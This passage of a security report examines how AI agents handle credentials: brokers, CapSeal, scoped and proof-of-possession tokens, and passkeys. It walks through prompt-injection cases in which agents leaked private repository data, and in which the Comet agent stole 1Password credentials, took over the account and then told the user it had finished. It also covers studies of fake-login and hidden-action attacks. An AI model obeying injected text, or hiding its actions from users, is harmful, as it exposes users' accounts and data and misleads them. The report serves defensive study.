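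- Over-broad scope means that a credential permits far more than the task needs, and for far longer.
- Missing attribution means that a service can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) gives an unpleasant twist on this. The worm made its commits under the name "claude", so a developer glancing at the project's history might have taken them for a coding agent's work.

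### One request through a broker

A credential broker makes authenticated requests on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never holds the key. Suppose a developer wants an agent to report a broken checkout button in her company's public repository, `acme/shop`. She has already stored a GitHub token in the broker under the name `shop-issues`, and has specified that the broker may send it only to GitHub's API. The request then goes as follows:

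1. The agent names the connection and the operation, and supplies a title and description for the report. It doesn't supply a key.
2. The broker identifies the program that is asking and checks its policy, which says whether this agent may create issues in this repository.
3. The broker compares the destination with its own record. A hostile page can't get the token sent to another site just by persuading the agent to ask.
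4. The broker adds the token and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
5. GitHub checks the token, creates the issue and replies.
6. The broker removes anything sensitive from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

| Stage | What the model sees | What goes over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | Connection `shop-issues`, operation "create issue", repository `acme/shop`, the title "Checkout button does nothing" and a description | Nothing to GitHub yet |
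| The broker sends the request | Nothing | `POST /repos/acme/shop/issues` to `api.github.com`, with an `Authorization` header containing the token, plus the title and description |
| GitHub replies | Nothing | Status 201 ("created"), technical headers and a full record of the issue |
| The broker returns the result | "Issue 218 created", with a link | Nothing further to GitHub |

The cleaning in step 6 matters because some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, particularly in error messages. Without it, the token could enter the model's context through one of these replies.

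The broker also has to run somewhere the agent can't inspect, such as another computer or a separate account on the same one. Astrix's free MCP Secret Wrapper fetches a key from a vault and passes it to an MCP server as an environment variable. This is safer than keeping the key in a configuration file, but the running server still holds the key, much like the programs that Bitwarden's toolkit starts, so an agent that can inspect the server could read it. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper also does nothing about keys that grant too much access or last too long.

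Companies can now use commercial or open-source brokers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* that a commercial broker became generally available in November 2026. A month earlier, Pogorelec (2026) described in *AI Agent Gateway* an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that keeps credentials out of agents' configuration files and checks every MCP tool call against a profile.

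### CapSeal

A broker that attaches a key to whatever request the agent writes would still give the agent a lot of power. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a stricter design based on capabilities, which Hardy recommended for the confused deputy problem. The agent registers a session with a broker on the same machine, then asks for permission to make one narrow kind of request. Under its policy, the broker grants permission, refuses it or requires further approval. If permission is granted, the agent receives a temporary handle, which it uses to ask the broker to act. The broker carries out the action with the real secret and records it in a log designed to reveal tampering.

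A stolen handle is of little use to an attacker because it works only in the session that requested it, and only until it expires or reaches its quota. Each request that uses the handle must also include a new sequence number, a fresh random value and a recent timestamp, so an attacker can't record a valid request and send it again.

For web requests, the broker checks the method, host and path first, then the size and headers, and rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies. It also checks the request body against a schema, which lists the fields that may appear and the type of value each may hold. Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that may only send chat requests of a set form to one address. For SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote computer, the broker runs the command itself. It accepts only commands that match an approved template, and it checks the remote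 computer's cryptographic identity first. Developers who rely on forwarding their SSH keys through other programs would have to change how they work.

The abstract describes a prototype written in the Rust programming language and an evaluation plan, but the body of the paper also reports results from scripted attacks and ordinary tasks run against local servers. The attacks exposed the API key in every trial when the agent had direct access to it, and in none when the agent used CapSeal. This confirms that the prototype works as designed, though the result is unsurprising because the agent never received the key.

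Jin and colleagues also tested the harder problem of whether an agent could use a credential outside its permitted scope. No attack succeeded, even in the two comparison systems without CapSeal, so the attacks were too weak to show whether the extra checks help. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, so speed is no reason to avoid a broker. An attacker with full control of the machine could still read the secrets in the broker's memory, a threat that Jin and colleagues leave out of scope.

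### A test of a working product

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, which is already in use. They ran the tests on the company's platform, so this isn't an independent audit, but they describe the set-up carefully and report a failure.

In Corvic's design, code written by an agent runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and receives only the names of its connectors, which are stored connections to outside services. The vault adds the credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. They included a call that should succeed as well as calls that should fail, because otherwise a sandbox with no network connection would have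 looked perfectly secure.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. The code could call GitHub as a signed-in user without holding a credential. A search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables found nothing that looked like a key, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three services that send back whatever they receive returned no authorisation header, which suggests the vault hadn't attached the GitHub token to requests for other sites. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a key. The probes also timed out when they tried to reach the internal addresses where cloud providers issue credentials to programs.

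The call to FRED reached the service but failed because FRED expects its key in the web address, and someone had configured the connector to send it in a header. No secret leaked, so Kenney and colleagues didn't count this as a security failure. But it shows an everyday drawback of brokers, since each service has its own rules and someone has to enter them correctly.

The evidence that the vault can add a working credential therefore comes from a single GitHub connection. The probes were also fixed checks of the sandbox, and none used hostile text to try to steer a model. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens when a permitted site redirects a request elsewhere, or when an attacker takes over the permitted site. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established set of prompt-injection attacks against an agent that uses the vault.

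### Tokens that are worth less to a thief

A broker hides a key but doesn't change what the key can do, so someone who breaks into the broker can use every long-lived key inside from any machine. Kenney and colleagues cite a warning from June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with it and advised them to replace their credentials.

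OAuth tokens can reduce this risk because they carry limited permissions and expire. The OAuth token exchange standard lets a program trade one token for another. In the bug-report example, the broker would send a token representing the developer to the authorisation server that issues the service's tokens. In exchange, it would request a token that can only create issues in `acme/shop` and expires in ten minutes. The new token can name the agent as the actor making the request and the developer as the subject on whose behalf it is made. If the service logs both, people reading the logs can tell the agent and the developer apart, which helps with missing attribution.

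Even a ten-minute token is a bearer secret for ten minutes. DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties it to a cryptographic key:

1. The program that will use the token creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorisation server issues a token linked to the public key.
3. For every request, the program signs a short statement that includes the method, the address, the time and a unique identifier.
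4. The service accepts the token only if the signature matches the linked key. It can also reject a statement that it has seen before.

Someone who copies only the token can't produce the signature. But DPoP doesn't specify where the private key must be kept, so malware may find it in a file next to the token and take both. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can show who sent a bug report but not whether the contents were changed.

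GitGuardian says the Nx attackers used stolen credentials within two to four hours, by which time a ten-minute token would have expired. According to Elastic Security Labs, the 2026 version of Shai-Hulud could spread only when it found a token that allowed publishing without two-factor authentication. If that token had been tied to a key in secure hardware, the attackers couldn't have used it from their own machines. But malware still running on the developer's computer might have been able to request new tokens or signatures, so hardware alone might not have stopped the worm.

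The main obstacle is limited adoption of OAuth. Trail of Bits points out that many MCP servers ask for API keys because the services behind them don't support it. A broker is most useful in these cases because it can keep the key out of the agent's reach until the service supports OAuth.

### Harmful requests that the policy allows

In the GitHub MCP demonstration, a prompt injection exposed a user's private data without anyone stealing a key. The user had connected Claude to GitHub and asked it to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contained the injection. Claude read the user's private repositories and put what it found, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America, into a public pull request. Invariant Labs stresses that the GitHub tools were working correctly.

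A broker with the same permissions would have allowed all of this. Claude read an issue, read some private files and opened a pull request, all of which the user's token permitted. Every request went to GitHub, so checking the destination wouldn't have helped. CapSeal's schemas could ensure that a pull request has a title and a description, but they would accept a description that contained a salary.

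Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their risk ratings, which multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. They estimate that a vault lowers the risk score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection hidden in content that the agent reads falls only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions falls from 20 to 15. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a vault doesn't remove permissions from the token it protects.

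Narrower policies would help more. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, but it would also have blocked any task that needs both repositories. Invariant Labs suggests letting an agent use only one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. This is less restrictive, since the agent could still work on a private project in another session, but it would hinder a developer who wants to copy a fix from one project to another.

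Checking the content of requests catches some leaks too. GitHub (2025) introduced automatic scanning for secrets in MCP tool calls that involve public repositories, which can stop an agent from posting an access token there. But a scanner that looks for credentials won't block a salary or a customer's home address. In the bug-report example, a malicious comment might persuade the agent to include a customer's address in the description. The broker would receive a correctly formed request to create an issue in `acme/shop`, which its policy allows, so it would add the token and send the request.

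## What prompt injection can still reach

Password managers leave a similar gap on websites, because the agent chooses every click after the login. In late 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity showed that an attacker could steer an agent into a password manager's own vault.

### How Comet opened a 1Password vault

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can act in any account the user has open. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership that brought the 1Password extension into Comet. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test of the two together, in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, Comet treated the hidden text as part of the request. It opened the user's 1Password account on the web, read a stored username and password, and sent them to the researchers. It then told the user that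 it had finished the task.

In a second version, Comet also changed the account password and handed over everything else needed to sign in from a new device. A real attacker could then have opened the whole vault. According to Zenity Labs, a second sign-in factor on the 1Password account would have prevented this takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords in the first version.

1Password's main defence against takeover is to require both the account password and a Secret Key on any new device. The Secret Key is a long code that the user's own device generates and that 1Password can't recover. This works well against an outsider who has stolen or guessed the password. But Comet was already inside the user's browser and, much like Hardy's compiler, had permissions that the author of the invitation lacked.

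The attack relied on three conditions. Comet did not firmly separate the user's request from text written by a stranger. The 1Password extension, when unlocked, automatically signed the browser in to 1Password.com, so Comet only had to visit the site. The extension also stayed unlocked for up to eight hours in the default configuration that Zenity tested.

Other agents have had related problems. The Next Web mentions demonstrations in which prompt injection made AI browsers leak credentials, and Anthropic's Claude extension was among those affected.

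### How the two companies responded

Zenity reported the problem to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password began investigating the next day and decided on 24 November that it wasn't a vulnerability in its product, though it said the report had contributed to planned improvements. Perplexity acknowledged the problem on 4 December. 1Password published an advisory on 30 January 2026, and Perplexity introduced its new protections on 13 February.

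*Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) calls this an "ecosystem-level risk" and stresses that nobody broke 1Password's encryption or bypassed its controls. That is accurate, but automatic sign-in was 1Password's own convenience feature, so the company could remove one of the three conditions by itself. The advisory also notes that the extension gives access to only one item at a time and has no command to export everything. These limits would slow a thief who wanted the whole vault but wouldn't matter to one who had taken over the account.

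1Password added a setting that turns automatic sign-in off. Users could also turn on "Ask before filling", which requires confirmation before the extension fills in a login. According to 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts*, malicious websites can't hide these prompts. Zenity Labs concluded that the two settings together would have stopped the attack, but users had to find and change them.

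Perplexity improved its detection of injected text and made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. It also let users block the agent from specific sites. Zenity Labs considers site blocking the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of how injected text has influenced the agent. However, it was also optional, and users had to add each site themselves.

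CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* correctly reports that Perplexity made fixes in February 2026, but Comet users who kept the default settings still had automatic sign-in and a long unlock period when Zenity published its findings.

### Which conditions remain

1Password has since changed one of the risky defaults, automatic sign-in. In July, hegguardo (2026) asked on the company's support forum why the feature had disappeared, in a thread titled *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*. A 1Password employee replied on 28 July that the company had temporarily disabled it and that users would have to unlock 1Password.com manually. Support staff had told the same user that the company was adding safeguards and hoped to bring the feature back. 1Password's *Product updates* for versions 8.12.44 and 8.12.46, from November 2026,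 don't mention its return.

The employee didn't say why 1Password had disabled the feature, and the Comet case may not be the only reason. In a separate advisory, 1Password explains that the extension used to accept automatic sign-in requests from any page on a domain it controlled. Some were marketing pages hosted on other companies' platforms, so an attacker who compromised one of them might have obtained sign-in details. Nobody obtained any this way, and since version 8.12.21 fewer pages can make these requests.

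It is less clear whether the eight-hour unlock period has changed. 1Password's guide to its lock settings explains how to choose a shorter period but doesn't give the default. Anyone who uses an agent in their own browser should probably check this setting.

Agentic Mode, which hides the extension's buttons while an agent controls a tab, came out after the Comet research and solves part of the problem. It would have stopped Comet from using the extension to fill in the current account password during the takeover. Its effect on automatic sign-in is harder to assess, because that happens through messages between the website and the extension, without a click. 1Password's setup guide says an agent can reach only the items approved for the current task, which should also rule out automatic sign-in to the vault, but the company's security documentation doesn't cover the web vault. If the user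 had already signed in to 1Password.com, the agent could presumably open the vault like any other website.

| Condition in the Comet case | Does Agentic Mode close it? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions from a stranger | No | Perplexity improved its detection |
| The extension signs in to 1Password.com automatically | Probably, but the documentation doesn't discuss the web vault | 1Password disabled the feature in 2026, for now |
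| The extension stays unlocked for hours | No, but the agent can't use its buttons | Users can shorten the period; the current default is unclear |
| The extension fills in a password without asking | Yes, in tabs that the agent controls | Users can turn on a prompt |
| The agent can open any site, including the vault | No | Comet users can block chosen sites |

These answers assume that Agentic Mode recognises the agent, which Comet users shouldn't take for granted.

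In August, 1P_SimonH (2026) announced in *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* that 1Password now also blocks attempts to paste the Secret Key into a website. This should help people who land on a fake 1Password page. It would do less against an agent that has read the key on the screen, since the agent can send text without pasting it.

### False login steps

The Comet attack took place on the real 1Password site. An attacker can also invent a reason to log in and send the agent to a fake site. *LoginTrap* tests this second kind of attack. The researchers copied 80 real webpages in areas such as travel and shopping, and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing products. They gave each copy a notice that made logging in look necessary and linked to a login page they controlled. A language model wrote the notices; it was given the page's content but not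 the user's request.

The agents carried made-up personal data, and an attack counted as a success only if an agent typed some of it into the false form. In tests of four models running in Browser-Use, an open-source agent, the agents went to the false login in 93% of tasks and entered data in 86%. Each of the 80 pages deceived an agent at least once in nine attempts with each model. A second experiment ran GPT-4o in three different agents, and the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average.

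Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent at filling in the form once they reached it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped halfway or went back to the original task. The researchers suggest that a model better at finishing tasks may also be better at finishing the attacker's task. The defences they tried, including warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions, reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

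These models are older than those in the 2026 tests described below, so the percentages may overstate the current risk. The agents also held the data themselves, whereas a password manager would have kept passwords out of their reach. Website matching would have stopped 1Password from filling a saved login into the false pages.

Matching doesn't protect a phone number or booking reference that is already in the agent's context, because the agent can type those without the vault. Also, by default, 1Password can suggest a login saved for `auth.example.com` on other subdomains, such as `support.example.com`. If an attacker controls one of those subdomains, its pages will match.

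Matching also doesn't check whether the task needs a login. Suppose the traveller asks an agent to compare fares, and a comment on the airline's real site persuades it that members must sign in first. The address matches, and the approval prompt names an airline she uses. The agent has already followed one stranger's instruction, and if she approves, it goes from reading public pages to having access to her account.

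Having the password manager match passwords to sites helps because agents may be bad at it. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compared single web agents with teams of agents that divide up a task. Each agent in a team sees only part of the context, which makes it harder to check whether a password belongs on a site. They ran three attacks, including one that asked for credentials on a false page. For each attack, the team was much more vulnerable than the single agent in at least one combination of model and settings. A check in the browser extension gives the same result however many agents are involved.

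### Harmful actions in the right account

After the login, 1Password leaves the agent's behaviour to the agent product's own safeguards. This is reasonable, since 1Password can't determine whether the traveller wanted to cancel her old ticket. But a user who trusts 1Password with the login also relies on the agent's maker, such as Anthropic, for everything that follows.

Harm at this stage can look like ordinary work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to mislead agents and hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing message in the inbox contains an injection, and if it works, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The agent has used the mailbox normally and hasn't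 leaked any secrets, but the user misses the deadline.

The user could read the log of what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. They therefore required most attacks in the competition to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. If the agent changed the contact address on the traveller's booking but reported only that it had moved her flight to Friday, the report would be true, and she would have little reason to look further.

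Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that scanning incoming text for instructions and blocking them is based on a misunderstanding of the problem, because many attacks contain false claims instead of suspicious commands. In their example, someone asks for a travel refund by email and says that the head of the department has approved it. The agent should probably act on the request if the claim is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false.

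To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed some authority, such as a company policy that allowed the assistant to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two commercial-style filters, versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, could hardly distinguish the two kinds of email, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

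The models weren't much better at keeping to what the user had asked for. When the user wanted only a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that included a claim of authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. That training apparently taught it to recognise a familiar style of attack, but not to keep to the user's request.

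Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always supply a false context in which the harmful action would be right, and a rule strict enough to reject that context will also reject it when it is true. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can't check the context, for example by looking up the approval in the company's own system. In the traveller's case, an agent that reads an email announcing a cancelled flight should confirm the cancellation on the airline's site before buying anything new.

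### Account recovery through email

Access to an email account can lead to access to other accounts. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link or code sent to their email address, and anyone who can read that message can usually choose a new password. The vault and website matching don't prevent this, because a reset doesn't require the old password.

If an agent can read the user's inbox, an attacker can start a password reset, and the injection then only has to make the agent reveal the reset message, as in OpenAI's example of the restaurant booking.

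The closest published evidence is Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Perplexity hired the company to test Comet before its launch, and Trail of Bits demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. A password reset code is text in an email, so an agent that leaks other emails could presumably leak the code too. The audit doesn't prove that an attacker could complete a reset, which also depends on the timing and on the other website.

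Stronger logins don't necessarily help, because an attacker can go through account recovery instead. If a site will replace a lost passkey after an email check, for example, the attacker only needs to pass that check. A second factor does help if it arrives somewhere the agent can't read, such as an app on the traveller's phone. A 1Password account is better protected than most against this attack, because access to the mailbox doesn't reveal the Secret Key.

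The simplest precaution is to keep the agent out of the main inbox. The traveller could copy the booking reference into her request, or forward the airline's confirmation to a separate mailbox that no account uses for recovery. Either would take her a minute and protect her even if the injection worked.

### How often injection succeeds now

Two large tests from 2026 give very different figures, partly because they measured different things.

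The more recent one appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents available on 17 July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

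| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with automated review | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, OpenAI's automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

A later section explains how automated review works. The Claude models appear to have resisted nearly all of these attacks without a reviewer (second row), which may be the most impressive result.

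There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to an agent that signs in to websites. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for every model, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. Those safeguards might have stopped some of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic paid for the test, although it did not see the scenarios beforehand.

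Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level, if the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario aren't really independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Counting each scenario only once leaves 72 results and raises the upper limit to about 4%.

A more basic limitation is that Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, not any of the models in the table. A determined attacker would adapt to the target. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against one email assistant, but an automated attacker that kept adjusting the context succeeded 96.7% of the time. That was a different system, so the result is weak evidence about Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol in particular, but it is a good reason not to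 treat a low score on fixed attacks as a guarantee.

In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants adapted their attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

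These are 2025 models, and most ran with their reasoning mode off. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates include every attempt, even early experiments by inexperienced participants, so they don't measure how often a skilled attacker's best message would work.

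### What a low rate means when an attacker can retry

An attacker can easily send another email or post another review, so even a 0.5% success rate can be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
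|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude models without checks, July 2026) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, July 2026) | 45% | 99.8% | Almost certain |

The independence assumption is only roughly true. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times to the same agent, the results will tend to be the same, so the true chance of success is probably lower than the table suggests. An attacker who changes the message after each failure could do better. The competition offers some support for the calculation, because participants as a group didn't run out of ideas, and the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts.

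An attacker can also send one message to many people. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.5% chance of following it, the expected number of victims is five. This holds even if the agents' responses aren't independent, because expected values add either way.

An attacker may be able to beat the average success rate. Anyone can subscribe to the same agent as the victim and test attacks in private, where failures don't alert anyone. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The reruns used the same scenarios, and a real victim's inbox would look different, so the rate in practice would probably be lower. Still, a message that has already worked in testing could have a chance of success much closer to one in two than to one in 200.

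## What a fingerprint or face check proves

Even when an injected instruction fools the agent, the attack can fail if a person has to approve the harmful step. Many products ask for that approval with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, argues that such a check must establish that a human is present and link a deliberate approval to a specific action. Most checks in use today establish presence well but link the approval to the action only partly, if at all.

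### Four claims that people run together

When the traveller puts her finger on the sensor, an observer might conclude any of four things:

1. Someone touched the device.
2. The person who enrolled the fingerprint touched it.
3. That person saw this particular request.
4. That person understood it.

*Web Authentication* (2026), the passkey specification from the web standards body W3C, defines user presence and user verification. A test of user presence is a simple interaction, usually a touch, with a yes-or-no result. By definition, it can't recognise a fingerprint or check a PIN. User verification does one or the other to distinguish one user from another, but it doesn't give the website a name. Two verified logins with the same passkey show that the same user made both, but W3C warns that this "user" may be more than one person. For example, a couple might both enrol a finger on the family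 tablet or share its PIN.

The same document defines user consent as agreeing to what one is asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. No field in the signed data records whether the user read or understood it. Yet the standard also describes a passkey signature as the device's assertion that the user "has consented to a specific transaction", even though the device detected only a finger or a PIN.

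| Method | Someone was there | The enrolled person was there | That person saw the request | That person understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on "Allow" in a web page | No, an agent can click too | No | No | No |
| Touch on a simple security key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Touch ID in a password manager's prompt | Yes | Yes, if nobody else has enrolled a finger | The app displayed it, but the website gets no proof of this | No |
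| Passkey login with a fingerprint | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Only the name of the site | No |
| Payment dialog drawn by the browser, with a signature over the details | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | The browser displayed the payee and amount | No |

Even the best entries in the fourth column are weaker than they look. Software can provide evidence that it displayed a request, but it can't show that anyone read it. (Whether the displayed text was true is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

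### When the fingerprint stays on the Mac

Touch ID unlocks 1Password locally, on the Mac. The sensor passes the scan to a secure chip, which compares it with the enrolled fingerprints. If one matches, the chip unlocks a key for the app, which can then decrypt the login.

The airline can't tell whether the traveller approved the login with a fingerprint, so it can't require one before accepting a login from an agent. It receives a username and password, just as if the traveller had typed them, and its records would look much the same if a thief had typed them. The only evidence of the approval is on the traveller's side, in the usage history that 1Password keeps for each login.

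Local unlocks are easy to introduce because they work with any site that has a password form, without changes to the site. They are also a sensible way to protect a vault. But the fingerprint authorises only what the local app ties to it. In 1Password, that is the release of the selected logins to one agent session.

### What a passkey signs

A passkey gives the website evidence it can check for itself. If the traveller logs in to the airline with one, the sequence is:

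1. The airline's server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, containing the challenge, the type of operation and the address of the page that is asking. It then computes a hash of the record.
3. The browser sends this hash and the airline's domain name to the authenticator, the phone, security key or chip that holds the private key.
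4. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to that domain and asks the traveller for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
5. The authenticator adds some data of its own and signs the result.
6. The server checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration. It also checks that the challenge, address and flags are the ones it expects.

In the simplest case the signature covers 69 bytes:

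| Part | Size | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site hash | 32 bytes | A hash of the domain the passkey belongs to | The browser names the domain, and the authenticator checks that it matches the key |
| Flags | 1 byte | Separate bits for user presence and user verification, among others | The authenticator |
| Counter | 4 bytes | A number that rises with each signature, to help detect copied keys; some devices leave it at zero | The authenticator |
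| Client data hash | 32 bytes | A hash of the operation type, challenge and page address | The browser, using the site's challenge |

The lowest bit of the flags byte, with a value of 1, indicates presence, and the third-lowest, with a value of 4, indicates verification. The first two claims in the list above differ only in the verification bit. If the other bits are 0, a touch on a simple security key gives a flags value of 1, and a matching fingerprint gives 5.

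A website can mark user verification as required, preferred or discouraged. The default, "preferred", lets a login succeed without it. An airline that wants evidence that the enrolled person was there has to choose "required" and then check that the user-verification flag is set.

The flags are also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. W3C allows authenticators that are ordinary software, and notes that one built into the browser may be no more trustworthy than the browser itself. A rogue authenticator could set both flags with no user present. Sites concerned about this can ask for attestation, signed evidence of what kind of device holds the key, when the user registers.

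The browser supplies the site's identity because it has the address it actually loaded. A fake airline page could give the real airline's name, and the traveller or her agent might believe it. The browser allows a page to claim only its own domain or a broader one that contains it, so a page at `login.example.com` can use a passkey for `example.com` but not one for `com` or `m.login.example.com`. On the fake airline's page, the browser passes on the fake domain and the authenticator finds no matching key. Everyone has to trust the browser, since a compromised one could name any site.

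The 69 bytes don't describe what the user wants to do after logging in. The challenge is random, so a signature for a login has the same form as a signature that confirms a new contact address. Suppose the airline asks for a passkey before it changes contact details, and an injection sends the agent to that page just when the traveller expects a login request. The browser's dialog would name the right airline for either request, so she might well approve, and her signature would be valid for the change.

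### Tying an approval to one payment

An action-bound approval fixes this by including the details of the action in the signed data.

Suppose the fare difference is €84.00, the airline's merchant number is 412 and the time is 14:05. The traveller's device adds the payee, the amount in cents and the time, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 253:

412 + 8,400 + 1,405 = 10,217, which leaves a remainder of 97.

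That remainder is the hash. The device has a private key, 147, which never leaves it. The bank has the matching public key, the numbers 3 and 253. To sign the hash, the device raises 97 to the power of 147 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 253, which is 180. To check the signature, the bank raises 180 to the power of 3, which gives 5,832,000, and divides by 253, which leaves a remainder of 97 again.

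Now suppose that something between the device and the bank changes the amount to €840.00 and keeps the signature:

| | Approved payment | Altered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | 412 | 412 |
| Amount in cents | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| Time | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Sum | 10,217 | 85,817 |
| Hash the bank calculates from the payment | 97 | 50 |
| Hash the bank recovers from the signature, 180 | 97 | 97 |
| Result | The bank accepts | The bank refuses |

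To get the altered payment through, an attacker would need a signature on 50, and making one requires the private key.

The toy version is easy to break. Adding €2.53 to the amount leaves the remainder unchanged, so the bank would accept €86.53 with the old signature. Anyone who factors 253 into 11 × 23 can also work out the private key. Real systems use much larger keys and a hash such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. There is no known practical way to find two payments with the same SHA-256 hash.

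The signature alone doesn't stop someone from submitting the same payment twice, because the details haven't changed and the signature will still verify. Including the time in the signed details lets the bank reject old approvals, but the bank also has to record which approvals it has already accepted. That record would help when an agent submits a payment again because the confirmation page was slow to load.

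An action-bound signature also can't correct a mistake made before the signing. If an injection changes the amount to €840.00 before the prompt appears and the traveller approves it, the device signs the resulting hash, 50, and the bank's check passes.

### European rules and the browser's payment dialog

European banks have had to do something like this for most online payments since 2019. Under the technical rules that accompany the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either must invalidate it. The rules let each bank choose the technology, and many use a prompt in their own phone app.

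A traveller with a European card would therefore probably have to approve the €84.00 payment herself, no matter how her agent reached the payment page. But the rules let banks skip the check in some cases, including many payments of up to €30. If the agent bought a €20 seat she hadn't asked for, the charge might go through without any prompt.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes how to do the same thing with a passkey and a dialog drawn by the browser. W3C (2023) presented an earlier draft as a way to reduce the inconvenience at checkout of the strong authentication that PSD2 requires. The shop asks the bank for a challenge and a list of the customer's passkeys, then asks the browser to open the dialog, which shows the payee, the amount and the card. If the customer agrees, she uses her passkey to sign the displayed details. The shop forwards the signature to the bank, which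 checks it before authorising the payment.

A bank could try to get the same result from an ordinary passkey by putting a hash of the payment into the challenge. W3C argues against this because the challenge exists to stop an attacker from reusing an old signature, every bank would have to invent its own format, and an ordinary passkey prompt doesn't show the customer the payment. The last reason matters most for agents. In Secure Payment Confirmation, a malicious page can't bypass the dialog, and a script can't alter the payment details in the signed data.

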